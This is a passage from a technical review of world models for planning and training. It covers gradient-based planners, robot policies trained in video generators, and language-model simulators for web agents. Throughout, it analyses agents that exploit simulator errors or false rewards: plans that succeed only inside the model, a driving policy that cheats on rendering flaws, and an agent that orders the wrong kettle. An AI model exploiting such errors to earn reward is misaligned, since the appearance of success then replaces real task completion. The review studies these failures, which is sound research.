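Adversarial training helped on every task. It is less clear whether it makes gradient-based planning better than CEM, because each figure comes from 50 trials, so the difference between 98% and 92% is only three trials. The method also raised the success rate with a different world model, LeWorldModel, from 72% to 82% on Push-T and from 74% to 80% on Wall.

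The gradient-based planner has a larger advantage in speed. For each plan, CEM ran 30 rounds of 300 rollouts, or 9,000 in total, while the gradient-based planner took 100 steps. On Push-T, the gradient-based planner took from seconds to a couple of minutes to optimize one plan, depending on the settings, while CEM took from a few minutes to over half an hour on the same hardware. Each pass of adversarial training through the recordings took two hours for PointMaze and 14 minutes for Wall. Stronger attacks took longer to compute and were not consistently better.

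CEM also struggles when plans contain many numbers. In a test using recordings of people's movements, the planner had to bring a body into a target pose, and each action had 48 numbers. At the longest horizon, CEM ended up further from the target than gradient-based planning did, even without adversarial training. So CEM may have resisted exploitation on PointMaze partly because its search is weaker. A weaker search finds fewer model errors, but on harder problems it also finds fewer good plans.

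Retraining on corrected plans made no difference on two of its three tasks. This is surprising, because such retraining resembles what an online agent does when it acts on a bad plan and learns from the result. Agrawal and colleagues explain that retraining left the loss surface about as rough as before, whereas adversarial training smoothed it and reduced the gap. When they plotted the loss on Push-T for plans between the expert's actions and the planner's, the basin around the best plan was broader after adversarial training. On this account, correcting the model at the points the planner has visited leaves many nearby errors that make other plans look better than they are, much as KataGo's defences against known attacks did not prevent new ones.

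They conclude that more data and computation alone will not make gradient-based planning viable, but three tasks and a single pass of retraining are not enough to support that claim. The PointMaze results also complicate the explanation, because retraining raised success from 68% to 88% without reducing the gap. Success can therefore improve a good deal while the planner's predictions remain too optimistic. Frequent replanning may be part of the reason.

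Adversarial training also has a drawback, because it teaches the model to ignore some of the small but real differences between the results of different actions. In a test on Wall, large disturbances to the latent state considerably reduced success.

Adversarial training of the predictor does not necessarily protect an agent from an attacker. A planner that exploits its model receives correct observations but chooses actions whose outcomes the model predicts wrongly, whereas an attacker falsifies the observations. Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models*, study an attacker who slightly alters the camera image but not the environment. Every plan then starts from a wrong estimate of the current state, so even an agent that compares only two plans can choose the worse one. Training the predictor leaves the encoder unchanged. If the encoder maps images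 of two different situations to the same latent state, the predictor has to make the same prediction for both, however it was trained. Rathbun and colleagues therefore recommend making the encoder robust.

### GRASP and the gradient it blocks

Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models*, change the planner instead of the model. Their method, GRASP, is meant for long plans, where the gradient for an early action passes through dozens of predictions. It avoids most of this by breaking the rollout apart. The planner first guesses every intermediate latent state, roughly along a straight line from the start to the goal. It could then adjust states and actions together to minimize

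Σ ‖F(s_t, a_t) − s_t+1‖².

If the sum reaches zero, each state follows from the one before it according to the model, and the plan leads to the goal. Each term involves only one prediction, so a computer can calculate them all at once.

However, the planner can now alter the states as well as the actions, and the states contain many more numbers. As with the 10,000 pixels, tiny changes to each number can add up to a large effect. Psenka and colleagues took states far from the goal and moved them a small distance along the gradient. The new states were nearly identical to the originals, but the model predicted that each would reach the goal in a single step with every action set to zero. For the vacuum cleaner, this would be like imperceptibly altering the description of the hall until the model predicts that standing still will put the robot in the kitchen. The researchers found that the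 optimizer could get practically any prediction this way, from any starting state. It can therefore make the steps of a plan appear to connect without finding actions that work.

An obvious response is to ignore how the predictions depend on the state. Psenka and colleagues prove that this has a price. No differentiable loss over states and actions can have both of these properties:

- Its minimizers are plans in which every state follows from the previous one according to the model.
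- It is insensitive to the gradient of the model's prediction with respect to the state.

An intuitive reason is that a plan's steps depend on each other. To find that step 3 would work if step 2 ended in a different state, the planner needs information about how the prediction for step 3 changes with the result of step 2.

GRASP gives up the first property for most of the search and then partly restores it. It minimizes

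Σ ‖F(s̄_t, a_t) − s_t+1‖² + w·Σ ‖F(s̄_t, a_t) − g‖²,

where g is the goal, w is a fixed weight, and the bar means that the program treats the state as a constant when it calculates the gradient. The planner can move a state towards what the model predicts from the previous one, and it can change the action. It can't alter a state in order to change what the model predicts from it.

With this gradient blocked, the first sum alone would let the plan settle wherever its current actions lead, so the second sum pulls every prediction towards the goal. Random noise in the states helps the search escape dead ends, such as a straight route through a wall. After every 100 of these updates, GRASP runs an ordinary rollout from the real starting state and takes 25 gradient steps that use the gradient through the states but change only the actions. The model predicts each state in the rollout, so the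 planner can't change it directly.

On Push-T with 40-step plans, GRASP succeeded in 59.0% of trials. Letting the state gradient through reduced this to 46.6%. Leaving out the ordinary gradient steps reduced it to 1.6%, so the method still relies heavily on the gradient that it blocks in its other steps.

For longer plans, GRASP outperformed the alternatives. The table gives success rates in percent over 500 trials.

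| Plan length | CEM | Ordinary gradient planning | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 61.4 | 51.0 | 59.0 |
| 50 | 30.2 | 37.6 | 43.4 |
| 60 | 7.2 | 16.4 | 26.2 |
| 80 | 2.8 | 6.4 | 10.4 |

LatCo, a planner that adjusts the states without blocking the gradient, had a success rate of 15.0% at 40 steps and 0% at 70 and 80. GRASP was also the fastest of the four planners at every length in the table. Its median time for a successful 40-step plan was 8.5 seconds, compared with 35.3 seconds for CEM.

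But all these rates measure success inside the learned model. They show that GRASP is good at finding plans that reach the goal in the model, and a plan that did so because of a model error would count as a success. This measure may help explain why ordinary gradient-based planning beats CEM here from 50 steps onwards, although it lost to CEM in most of Agrawal and colleagues' simulator tests. The much longer plans and differences in the code could also contribute. Maes and colleagues count at least five recent papers with their own versions of CEM and warn that such differences undermine fair comparison. Their platform includes CEM, gradient descent and GRASP, so testing all three in a simulator should now be fairly easy.

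### Small steps from a good policy

A gradient-based planner need not change its plans much. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) starts with five plans proposed by a trained policy, takes one gradient step on each, and executes the first action of the best plan. The main version plans three steps ahead and deducts a small penalty from a plan's score when the value networks disagree. It needs 15 model predictions per decision, compared with 9,216 for the sampling planner it replaces.

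Spieler and Behnke looked for exploitation in a version built on Dreamer, which plans 15 steps ahead and has no penalty. They tested it on Acrobot Swingup, in which the agent has to swing a two-part pendulum upright. Predicted and actual returns differed little across three training runs with ten episodes each. They conclude that the policy may not be exploiting the model, probably because the horizon is short and the agent replans at every step.

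This is consistent with the PointMaze result, where the planner took 100 gradient steps from random actions and so had much more freedom to move away from the recordings. Spieler and Behnke suggest that their planner is less exposed to model errors because its actions stay close to the policy's. Their evidence is thin, since it comes from one task on which the agent averaged only 147 points out of a possible 1,000. A gap of a few dozen points would be a large part of that return. Berger and colleagues did find overestimated rewards in Dreamer-style agents, but over 50 imagined steps instead of 15.

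Staying close to a policy works well if the policy is good. With a strong policy, Dream-MPC averaged 725 points on eight DeepMind Control tasks, compared with 711 for the sampling planner and 706 for the policy alone. With a weaker policy, it raised the average from 367 to 433, but the sampling planner reached 657. When the researchers replaced the strong policy's proposals with 512 random plans and took five gradient steps on each, the score for a running humanoid fell from 531 to 7. The planner may have exploited errors in the model, or five steps may be too few to turn random movements into running. More gradient steps or a longer horizon also worsened performance on some tasks, which the researchers suspect was due to an inaccurate model.

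### Scoring a moment that never comes

A planner can also fail when its model is right. Vesessook and Yang's *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* (on the ICML website) examines agents that plan H steps ahead but execute only the first K before replanning. Many such agents score a plan by its state at step H, though they replan before reaching that step.

Suppose the vacuum cleaner plans 20 seconds ahead, executes the first 2 seconds and then replans. Each plan is scored only by how close the cleaner would be to its charging dock at second 20. A plan to circle for 10 seconds and then drive to the dock gets a perfect score. The cleaner circles for 2 seconds, makes a new 20-second plan and may start circling again. It could repeat this until its battery is empty. Someone who saw only the failures might blame the model, even though it predicted every movement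 correctly.

Vesessook and Yang found that performance recovered on Push-T and on TwoRoom, a navigation task, when the planner scored the state at step K instead. Summing a cost over every step substantially restored performance on a broader set of tasks. Some failures that seemed to come from the world model were therefore caused by how the planner scored its plans.

This can't explain the gap that Agrawal and colleagues measured, because they compared the same final step in the model and in the simulator. It might affect their comparison with CEM, though. Their gradient-based planner used a weighted loss over every predicted state, and on Push-T the first predicted state carries just over half the weight. CEM, as they describe it, scored only the last state. Some of the adversarially trained planner's lead over CEM on Wall could therefore come from its better loss function.

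Better timing doesn't fully solve tasks where getting closer to the goal can be the wrong move. In a version of TwoRoom with a distant door, the best planner with a single latent score succeeded in only 26.5% of trials. With the same kind of learned model, choosing intermediate waypoints and using a local controller to reach them raised the success rate to between 78.8% and 92.7%.

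## Robot policies trained inside video generators

A gradient-based planner searches for actions while the robot waits. Some researchers instead train a policy beforehand in a learned simulation, as Ha and Schmidhuber did with Doom. They train policies for robot arms and use a large video generator as the world model. The policies are *vision-language-action models*, neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction such as "put the banana on the plate" and output motor commands. These models usually learn by imitating demonstrations, which limits them to what the demonstrations cover. Reinforcement learning could improve them beyond the demonstrations, but on a physical robot someone has to reset the scene after every attempt.

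### From a generated frame to a policy update

The video generator replaces the robot and its surroundings in a loop.

1. The policy receives an image and outputs a short sequence of actions, often eight.
2. The generator takes the recent frames and these actions and produces the frames a camera would supposedly record.
3. The policy receives the generated frames and chooses its next actions.
4. A *success judge*, which is an image classifier or a vision-language model, examines the frames and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure.
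5. After a group of such rollouts, a learning algorithm makes the actions in the better ones more likely.

The usual algorithm is *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). It computes each rollout's *advantage* by subtracting the group's average reward from the rollout's reward, then dividing the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose the gripper closes a centimetre to the left of a banana. A real robot would lift nothing. But in most of the generator's training videos, an object rises after a gripper closes beside it, so the generated banana rises too and ends up on the plate. The judge returns a reward of 1. If two of the other seven rollouts in the group are genuine successes, the false reward changes the advantages as follows.

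| Rollout | Advantage with a correct reward for the miss | Advantage with the false reward |
|---|---|---|
| The miss | −0.54 | 1.21 |
| Each genuine success | 1.62 | 1.21 |
| Each of the other five failures | −0.54 | −0.72 |

The update now reinforces closing the gripper too far left as strongly as a good grasp. Later groups will contain more of these misses, and each will earn a reward as long as the generator repeats its mistake. If all eight rollouts really fail but the generator shows one as a success, that rollout's advantage is 2.47, the highest possible in a group of eight. False successes are therefore most harmful on tasks that the policy can't yet do.

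Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *World-VLA-Loop*, found that existing video models, such as Cosmos-Predict 2, often show the robot succeeding after slightly wrong actions. They point out that robot datasets consist mostly of successes, because researchers collected them for imitation learning.

### WoVR: keyframes and joint updating

*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou et al., 2026) calls such mismatches hallucinations and describes three measures meant to limit their effect on training. One is to always give the generator the first frame of the episode along with the four most recent ones, which keeps the scene from drifting over hundreds of frames. The other two concern how the policy uses the generator.

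WoVR starts some of its rollouts from *keyframes*, which are recorded frames from shortly before the point where the original policy tends to fail. A rollout from the beginning of a task has to generate the whole approach before the gripper touches anything, and by then the accumulated errors may turn a failure into a success. MBPO also branches from real states, but it picks them at random.

The other measure is to alternate between updating the model and updating the policy. The researchers train the generator on 1,500 recordings of the original policy and improve the policy inside it. They then record 1,000 episodes of the improved policy, retrain the generator on them, and resume policy training. Online agents such as MBPO also refit their models to new data, but far more often.

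Most of the tests use LIBERO, a collection of simulated manipulation tasks, so the "real" environment is a physics simulator. Starting from a policy that had seen one demonstration per task, WoVR raised average success from 40.5% to 69.5%. WMPO, an earlier method that trains in a video model without these safeguards, reached 50.9%. Reinforcement learning directly in LIBERO with the same 2,500 episodes reached only 44.6%. For a policy that had learned from all the demonstrations, and so had less room to improve, WoVR raised success from 88.1% to 96.0%.

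Jiang and colleagues removed each measure in turn on two of the four task suites.

| Version | Average success (%) |
|---|---|
| Original policy | 50.0 |
| Keyframes, generator trained on 1,500 recordings of the original policy | 75.8 |
| Keyframes, generator trained on 2,500 recordings of the original policy | 77.5 |
| Joint updating without keyframes | 79.7 |
| Joint updating and keyframes | 82.5 |

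With the same number of recordings, joint updating added 5 points and keyframes added 2.8. Training with a fixed generator already produced most of the improvement. Hallucination seems to have limited how much the policy improved, without making it worse than before training.

The training curves are better evidence of exploitation. Before the generator's update, success in the generated videos could keep rising while success in LIBERO lagged behind. After the update, the two agreed more closely. Exploitation would widen the gap between them during optimization, although Jiang and colleagues say they have no formal account of how hallucinations affect the policy.

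The policies also improved on physical robots, where each task had 30 trials. On a Franka arm, average success over three tasks rose from 51.1% to 80.0%, compared with 64.5% for WMPO. On an AgileX Piper, which has noisier control, it rose from 15.5% to 28.9%, compared with 18.9% for WMPO. The gains varied widely by task. The success rate for picking up a banana rose from 36.7% to 86.7%, while the rate for folding a towel rose from 10% to 20%, or from three successes to six.

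### HaWMPO: a smaller reward for doubtful video

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, leave the generator as it is and reduce the reward for segments that look unreliable, much as MOPO penalizes uncertain predictions. A separate network examines eight generated frames and the actions behind them, and outputs a hallucination score H between 0 and 1. To train it, the researchers generated videos from recorded actions and compared them with the actual recordings. The reward R then becomes

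(1 − αH)·R,

where α sets the strength of the penalty.

With their usual α of 0.3, the penalty is mild. Even if the detector gives the false grasp the maximum score of 1, that rollout keeps a reward of 0.7. In the group with two genuine successes, its advantage falls from 1.21 to 0.76, so the update still reinforces the miss. If it is the only rollout with a reward, the penalty does nothing, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the reduction and the advantage is still 2.47. (These figures treat each rollout as one segment.)

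Adding the detector raised average success over three LIBERO suites from 60.9% to 63.7%. Success rose by 8.0 percentage points on the Spatial suite and 2.6 on Object but fell by 2.4 on Goal. Raising α to 1 increased success on Goal from 61.6% to 66.2%. Chen and colleagues explain that rollouts in Goal accumulate more hallucinations and so need a stronger penalty.

The HaWMPO paper presents its system without the detector as a version of WoVR, but this version leaves out WoVR's joint updating, so the comparison doesn't show that HaWMPO beats the full method. On a physical G1 robot, HaWMPO succeeded in 32 of 40 trials, this version of WoVR in 29 and the original policy in 27. These differences are too small to be strong evidence that any of the three is better.

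On 50 segments labelled by people, the detector scored hallucinated segments above faithful ones in 94% of pairs. A standard measure of image quality did so in only 31%, which is worse than guessing, so a sharp image of a banana in the gripper is not evidence that the banana is really there. This test doesn't show how the detector performs once a policy has trained against it, when the remaining false successes are likely to be ones it misses.

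### New recordings and imagined branches

Liu and colleagues try to correct the generator by training it on failures. They collected *near-successes*, in which the robot fails the task only because of a small error in position. They pretrained the generator on 35,000 recordings of successes and failures from 23 simulated tasks, and needed roughly 50 successes and 50 failures for each new task. As in WoVR, they then add recordings of the improved policy to the generator's training data. On two physical tasks, placing a cup and pushing a cube, the first round of policy training raised success rates by 23.4 and 13.3 percentage points, respectively. A second round with the updated generator added another 13.3 points on average, though some of that gain may come from more training.

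*Rollback* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a robot policy by returning to exact earlier moments in real attempts, which a physical robot can't do. At a decision point in an attempt, the policy proposes other actions. The generator predicts what would follow each one, and a judge marks every continuation as a success or a failure. A tree search related to MuZero's spends more rollouts on branches that have succeeded so far. Each action's score is the share of its continuations that succeed, relative to the best alternative at the same point. Meanwhile, a physical robot runs the latest policy, and its recordings are used to keep updating the generator.

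A search that returns to successful branches will also return to branches that only appear successful. Luo and colleagues give the example of a wooden block that stays upright in the generated video when it should topple. Averaging over continuations doesn't help if the block topples in none of them, and only the real recordings can correct that error.

The researchers tested the method on pulling blocks from a Jenga tower, tossing a ball into a bucket, and playing a tabletop version of curling. After eight hours with one robot and 48 GPUs, the method averaged 57.9% success on the physical tasks. A method that used the same world model without going back to earlier decisions reached 46.7%.

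When Luo and colleagues stopped updating the generator, the policy's success rate at ball tossing ended at 26.7%, barely above the 25.6% it started with. With updates, it reached 40.0%, which is 12 more hits in 90 throws. On the Jenga task, the success rate was 64.7% with the fixed generator and 69.3% with the updated one, a gap of seven trials in 150 that could be chance.

### Errors of the video and errors of the judge

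A false reward can have two causes. The generator may show a grasp that would never have happened in reality, and the judge correctly scores what the video shows. Or the generator may correctly show the banana lying beside the plate, and the judge may wrongly score this as a success. A more realistic generator would fix only the first problem.

Researchers can check the judge separately by running it on real recordings. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) did this with 48 robot episodes that people had labelled, half of them successes. Researchers can check the generator separately by having people judge its videos, as they did for *DreamTrue* (2026), a robot world model. A bigger judge isn't necessarily better for training. Jiang and colleagues compared a small image classifier with a vision-language model that scored progress towards the goal. The policies trained with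 each judge were about equally good, but rollouts with the larger one took about three times as long.

The video generator in World-VLA-Loop also predicts the reward, meaning whether the task succeeded, from its internal state instead of from the finished frames. The generated video showed the correct outcome in 88.5% of test samples, and the predicted reward was correct in 87.25%. On the cube-pushing task, the video was right in 42 of 50 samples and the reward in 39, so the reward was wrong in at least three samples where the video was right.

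These averages don't separate false successes from false failures, and the share of a policy's rewards that are false depends on how often it succeeds. Suppose one in eight successes is scored as a failure, and one in eight failures as a success. If the policy really succeeds in 20 of 100 attempts, it receives on average 17.5 correct rewards and 10 false ones, so over a third of its rewards are false. If it succeeds in 80, about 3% are false.

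Luo and colleagues tested the generator and judge together by replaying the actions from eight failed Jenga attempts, five times each. The judge classified none of the 40 replays as successful. This is encouraging, but the actions came from real attempts, whereas the search during training favours actions that score highly under the generator and judge.

### Learning to drive in generated video

In *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025), Goff, Hogan and colleagues at comma.ai, a driver-assistance company, trained a driving policy in two kinds of simulator. The *reprojective* simulator uses a recorded frame and an estimate of how far away everything is to redraw the scene from a slightly different position. The redrawn images have visible flaws that depend on how far the simulated car has moved from the recorded one. The policy learned to predict the correct action from these flaws,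 which Goff and colleagues call cheating. For instance, if a smear appeared only when the car was too far left, the policy could use it to predict a turn to the right without attending to the lane markings, but real camera images have no such smears.

That cheating happened in the reprojective simulator, which isn't a learned world model. It also differs from a false grasp because the policy learned to copy a driving path rather than to maximize a reward. A second model computed that path, using a later part of the recording to work out how to get back on course.

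The paper documents a different error in the other simulator, a learned video generator. When the researchers commanded the car to drift half a metre sideways, the generated video showed a smaller drift, so a policy trained there would practise recovering from smaller mistakes than intended. The generator also receives frames from later in the recording, which pull the simulated drive towards the recorded ending. This would make a success reward unreliable, since even bad driving would tend to end well, but a policy trained only to copy a path gains nothing from it.

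Xiaomi has since trained a driving policy by reinforcement learning in a world model. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports that the policy had fewer collisions than a strong baseline, but the test was a closed-loop simulation, so it doesn't show how much of the gain would carry over to the road.

### How well generated success predicts real success

Developers can also use a video generator to test policies that were trained elsewhere. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, found that an early system of this kind ranked policies correctly, although it had difficulty generating realistic contact with objects. Later systems report high correlations with real success rates:

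- *ProWorld* (2026) reports 0.95 for three policies on four tasks. Its generator predicts the robot's joint positions as well as the video, and feeds both back to the policy.
- *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 for six policies, with GPT-5 as the judge. It replays each policy's recorded actions, so the policy never reacts to the generated frames.
- *Physical Canvas* (2026) reports that the average correlation rose from 0.60 to 0.89 when training also taught the model about the physical state.

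A high correlation can hide a large bias. If a generator added 20 points to every policy's success rate, the correlation would still be perfect. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found that both of the generators it tested made tasks easier than they really were. In DreamTrue's tests, the baseline generators followed the line

generated success = 0.919 × true success + 0.087.

In the video generator, a policy with a true success rate of 90% would appear to succeed 91% of the time, and one with a true rate of 10% would appear to succeed 18% of the time. The excess came mostly from failed grasps that the generator showed as completed. DreamTrue reduced the average error in estimated success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points and removed almost all of the overall bias. The true rates in that comparison came from a physics simulator.

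These correlations do not show that the generator would be accurate for a policy trained inside it. A policy trained elsewhere has not adapted to the generator's mistakes, whereas WoVR's training curves drifted apart as the policy adapted. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, therefore recommends testing whether a policy can exploit visual flaws, impossible contacts or mistakes in the reward. Choosing among many saved versions of a policy by their success rates in the generator is a milder form of the same optimization and is subject to the optimizer's curse.

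## Language models as simulators for agents

A language model is a neural network trained to continue text. Because its training text includes many web pages, manuals and program outputs, it can simulate a website or a computer, much as a video generator can simulate a robot's surroundings. Some agents use the simulator while acting, to predict what each possible click would do. Others train in it, and the language model generates all their observations.

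Practising on real websites is slow and sometimes harmful. An agent can't take back an order or restore a deleted item, and most sites can't be reset to an earlier state.

### Reasoning via Planning

*Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) introduces Reasoning via Planning (RAP), in which one language model proposes steps, predicts the state after each step and supplies part of the reward. A Monte Carlo tree search, the kind of search MuZero uses, selects which steps to explore.

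One test was Blocksworld, a puzzle about restacking blocks. The reward for a move combines the probability the model assigns to that move with the number of goal conditions met in the predicted state. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved, grouped by the minimum number of moves they require. The baseline is *chain-of-thought* prompting, in which a model writes out a single plan step by step.

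| Method | 2 moves | 4 moves | 6 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, LLaMA-33B | 17 | 2 | 0 |
| Chain of thought, GPT-4 | 50 | 63 | 40 |
| RAP, LLaMA-33B, 10 search passes | 100 | 86 | 26 |
| RAP, LLaMA-33B, 20 search passes | 100 | 88 | 42 |

Doubling the search to 20 passes improved the results, whereas exploitation would have made them worse. But 20 passes is a small search, and the reward could still be exploited because it gives a very large bonus to any predicted state that meets every goal condition. If the model wrongly predicted that the last block was in place, the search would choose the plan that led to that prediction.

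For school mathematics problems, RAP samples several answers to a subquestion and bases part of the reward on confidence, measured as the share of samples that give the most common answer. This lowers the reward for random errors, but an error the model makes every time gets the highest confidence score. RAP answered 48.6% of the problems correctly, compared with 29.4% for a single chain of thought. A majority vote over ten chains reached 46.8%, so most of the gain doesn't require a search.

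### WebDreamer

Gu, Zhang and colleagues applied the idea to websites in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2024). Their agent, WebDreamer, chooses each action as follows.

1. A language model looks at the current page and proposes several actions, such as clicking a link or typing in a search box.
2. It discards those that seem irrelevant to the task.
3. For each remaining action, it writes a short description of how the page would change.
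4. It rates each predicted outcome as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0). The action's score is the average over several predictions and ratings.
5. The agent executes the action with the highest score, observes the real page and starts again.

This is model predictive control with a horizon of one action. The baselines are a *reactive* agent, which acts without predicting anything, and a tree search, which tries actions on the actual site and resets the site to backtrack. The search was possible only on VisualWebArena, because the researchers hosted its three websites themselves, while the other two benchmarks use live websites. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

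| Agent | VisualWebArena (233 tasks) | Online-Mind2Web (100 tasks) | Mind2Web-Live (104 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | 17.6 | 26.0 | 20.2 |
| Tree search on the site | 26.2 | not possible | not possible |
| WebDreamer, GPT-4o as simulator | 23.6 | 37.0 | 25.0 |
| WebDreamer, Qwen2-VL-7B as simulator | 17.2 | 31.0 | 19.2 |
| WebDreamer, Dreamer-7B as simulator | 21.9 | 35.0 | 24.0 |

Dreamer-7B is Qwen2-VL-7B trained further on 3.1 million real web interactions, and is unrelated to Hafner's Dreamer agents. Without that training, using the small model as a simulator was no better than using no simulator on two of the three benchmarks. The gains with GPT-4o are consistent but modest, amounting to five more completed tasks than the reactive agent on Mind2Web-Live.

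Simulation seems to be the reason for the improvement. When Gu and colleagues removed it and had the scorer rate the proposed actions directly, most of the advantage over the reactive agent disappeared. WebDreamer took about three minutes on average to complete a shopping task, compared with 13 for the tree search and one and a half for the reactive agent.

### An invented order confirmation

In a hypothetical example, a shopping agent has to buy a blue kettle and is on the right product page. An advert beside the kettle shows a grey one with its own "Buy now" button. The agent simulates each of three possible clicks five times.

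| Click | Predicted result | Average score | Real result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Add to basket" | Blue kettle in the basket, all five times | 0.5 | Blue kettle in the basket |
| "Buy now" in the advert | Order confirmed for the blue kettle three times, for the grey one twice | 0.6 | Order placed for the grey kettle |
| "Returns policy" | Returns policy opens, all five times | 0 | Returns policy opens |

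The agent orders the grey kettle. WebDreamer's scale makes this kind of error harmful, because a correct intermediate step scores 0.5 and an apparently finished task scores 1. An action with an invented confirmation therefore outscores the correct step if the confirmation appears in more than half of the predictions. If the button had only opened the grey kettle's product page, the agent would have seen its mistake and could have gone back.

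### When one model does every job

When WebDreamer uses GPT-4o throughout, the same model proposes an action such as clicking "Buy now", predicts its result and rates the prediction. Suppose the simulator wrongly predicts a confirmation page for 20% of misleading buttons. If the scorer's errors were unrelated to the simulator's, it might accept one in five of these predictions, so 4% of the buttons would mislead the agent. But if both errors come from misreading the same advert, the scorer may accept nearly all of the false predictions, and the share of buttons that mislead the agent approaches 20%.

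The scorer has some chance of catching the error because it also receives a screenshot of the current page. Its instructions include a warning that the predicted changes may not match the real website and a direction to treat unreasonable ones as probable failures. This helps only if the model can detect an error during scoring that it missed during simulation.

Using Dreamer-7B as the simulator separates simulation from scoring, which GPT-4o still does. Performance was slightly lower than with GPT-4o alone, but this is weak evidence about correlated errors because Dreamer-7B is also a much smaller model. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes Simia-RL, a training method in which one language model acts as both simulator and judge. On a set of office tasks, agents trained this way did better than agents trained in the real environment. Correlated errors therefore don't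 necessarily outweigh the benefit of easily generated practice.

### DreamGym: training on simulated experience

WebDreamer chooses among only a few actions at a time, which limits its chances of finding one that looks good only because the simulator is wrong. Training an agent in a simulator increases this risk, because each update makes the agent more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes DreamGym, a system for this kind of training. Its simulator, called the *experience model*, is a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B.

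At each step, the agent chooses an action, and the experience model reasons about its consequences, then predicts the next state and the reward. The model bases both on the task, the history of the attempt and several similar past experiences that it retrieves from a store. The reward is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise. A standard algorithm such as GRPO then updates the agent.

DreamGym also creates new tasks by varying those on which the agent succeeds about half the time, because the agent learns little from tasks it always or never completes. False successes could distort this choice. If the simulator wrongly reports success in half the attempts at an impossible task, that task looks ideal for further practice.

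Chen and colleagues tested agents in the real versions of three environments: WebShop, an online shop; ALFWorld, a text-based household; and WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on realistic websites. The table gives success rates in percent for agents based on Llama-3.1-8B. All reinforcement learning used GRPO.

| Training | Real transitions | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
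| Imitation of recordings | 20,000 | 35.1 | 68.0 | 5.5 |
| Reinforcement learning in the real environment | 80,000 | 65.0 | 70.9 | 6.1 |
| DreamGym only | 0 | 63.9 | 66.3 | 9.1 |
| DreamGym, then the real environment | 5,000 | 75.0 | 75.9 | 9.7 |

The figure of zero excludes the recordings used to train the experience model. The recordings covered between 3,600 and 5,200 attempts per environment, or tens of thousands of real transitions at roughly ten steps per attempt. But they either already existed or were easy to collect, and the agent could then practise as much as it needed.

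The WebArena result is less impressive than Chen and colleagues make it sound. In their own table, agents trained only in DreamGym succeed in between 9.1% and 14.5% of tasks, across three base models and two learning algorithms. They write that these agents succeed in over 30% of tasks, but that figure is correct only as a relative improvement. The real-environment baseline was also at a disadvantage, because the researchers could run only four copies of the websites and the benchmark misjudged some attempts.

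On ALFWorld, agents trained only in DreamGym did 2 to 9 points worse than those trained in the real environment in all six comparisons. The gap might come from ordinary inaccuracy in the simulator or from agents exploiting its errors. Comparing success in the simulator with success in the real environment would help distinguish the two, but the published results include only success in the real environment.

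Chen and colleagues also prove that a policy's simulated and real returns can differ by at most

ε_R/(1 − γ) + 2γ·R_max·ε_P/(1 − γ)²,

where R_max is the maximum reward. ε_R is the simulator's largest error in the reward for any state and action, and ε_P is its largest error in predicting the next state, measured as a total variation distance. They argue that both errors can be very small in practice. But these are worst cases, not averages. If the simulator gives a reward of 1 for ordering a single wrong kettle, ε_R is 1 and the first term alone exceeds the most that any task can pay.

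### Qwen-AgentWorld: making the simulation harder

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes language models trained on more than 10 million recorded interactions to simulate seven kinds of environment, including web search, a command-line terminal and an Android phone. In the experiments that use these models as simulators, the agent is a separate model.

The developers can also instruct the simulator to create specific problems, such as incomplete search results that make the agent search again, or an installation that fails because the disk is full. The Qwen researchers report that agents trained in this controlled simulation outperformed agents trained only in real environments, with substantial gains on three tests of tool use and web search.

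A deliberately difficult simulation may help for the same reason that a temperature of 1.15 helped in the Doom experiment, where it made practice harder than the actual game. But the Qwen researchers choose specific difficulties instead of making everything noisier. They also give the simulator a detailed description of the starting state, such as the installed software and free disk space, so that it doesn't have to guess these details.

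### What simulators get wrong

Invented content became a problem for WebDreamer when it looked further ahead. Gu and colleagues found that simulating two or three actions ahead worked worse than simulating one, though still better than no simulation. The model tended to propose helpful-looking actions that weren't available on the predicted page, so all the simulated routes looked partly right and the scorer had trouble telling them apart. This is closer to overestimating every route than to overestimating a single bad one.

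They also measured how well the simulations support a choice between actions. In 141 situations from 44 web tasks, they compared the score of a correct action with the scores of wrong ones. With GPT-4o as the simulator, the correct action scored at least as high as every alternative in 81% of situations, but this held at every step in only 52% of tasks. With Dreamer-7B, the figures were 83% and 52%. The test counts ties as correct, so a simulator that makes every action look equally promising would score 100%.

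Simulators also lose track of earlier events. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 100 attempts simulated by DreamGym, and consistency dropped considerably when the simulator didn't have the attempt's history. Removing the simulator's step-by-step reasoning led to more factual errors.

Newer models still have trouble with actions that change the environment. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven frontier language models and found that they predicted the environment's state much less accurately after such actions than after those that leave it unchanged, a gap the paper calls the *state-change cliff*. This is a serious weakness for a shopping simulator, since ordering a kettle, unlike looking at one, changes the state. The paper also describes *silent state drift*, in which the simulated state gradually becomes wrong without any visible error.

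Simulators' tendency to predict success for attempts that fail is harder to measure. Gu and colleagues' longer simulations looked too favourable overall, but their ranking test doesn't count false completions separately. A useful test would have a simulator predict the results of many failed attempts and count how often it predicts success.

### Evidence of exploitation

Most of this evidence shows that simulators are inaccurate, not that agents learn to exploit them. The closest to direct evidence is *LOGIGEN* (2026), in which the language model simulates a customer instead of an environment. An agent learns to handle requests such as changing a booking, and a real database records what it does. The reward depends on the database, so the agent can't earn it just by getting the simulated customer to say that the task is complete.

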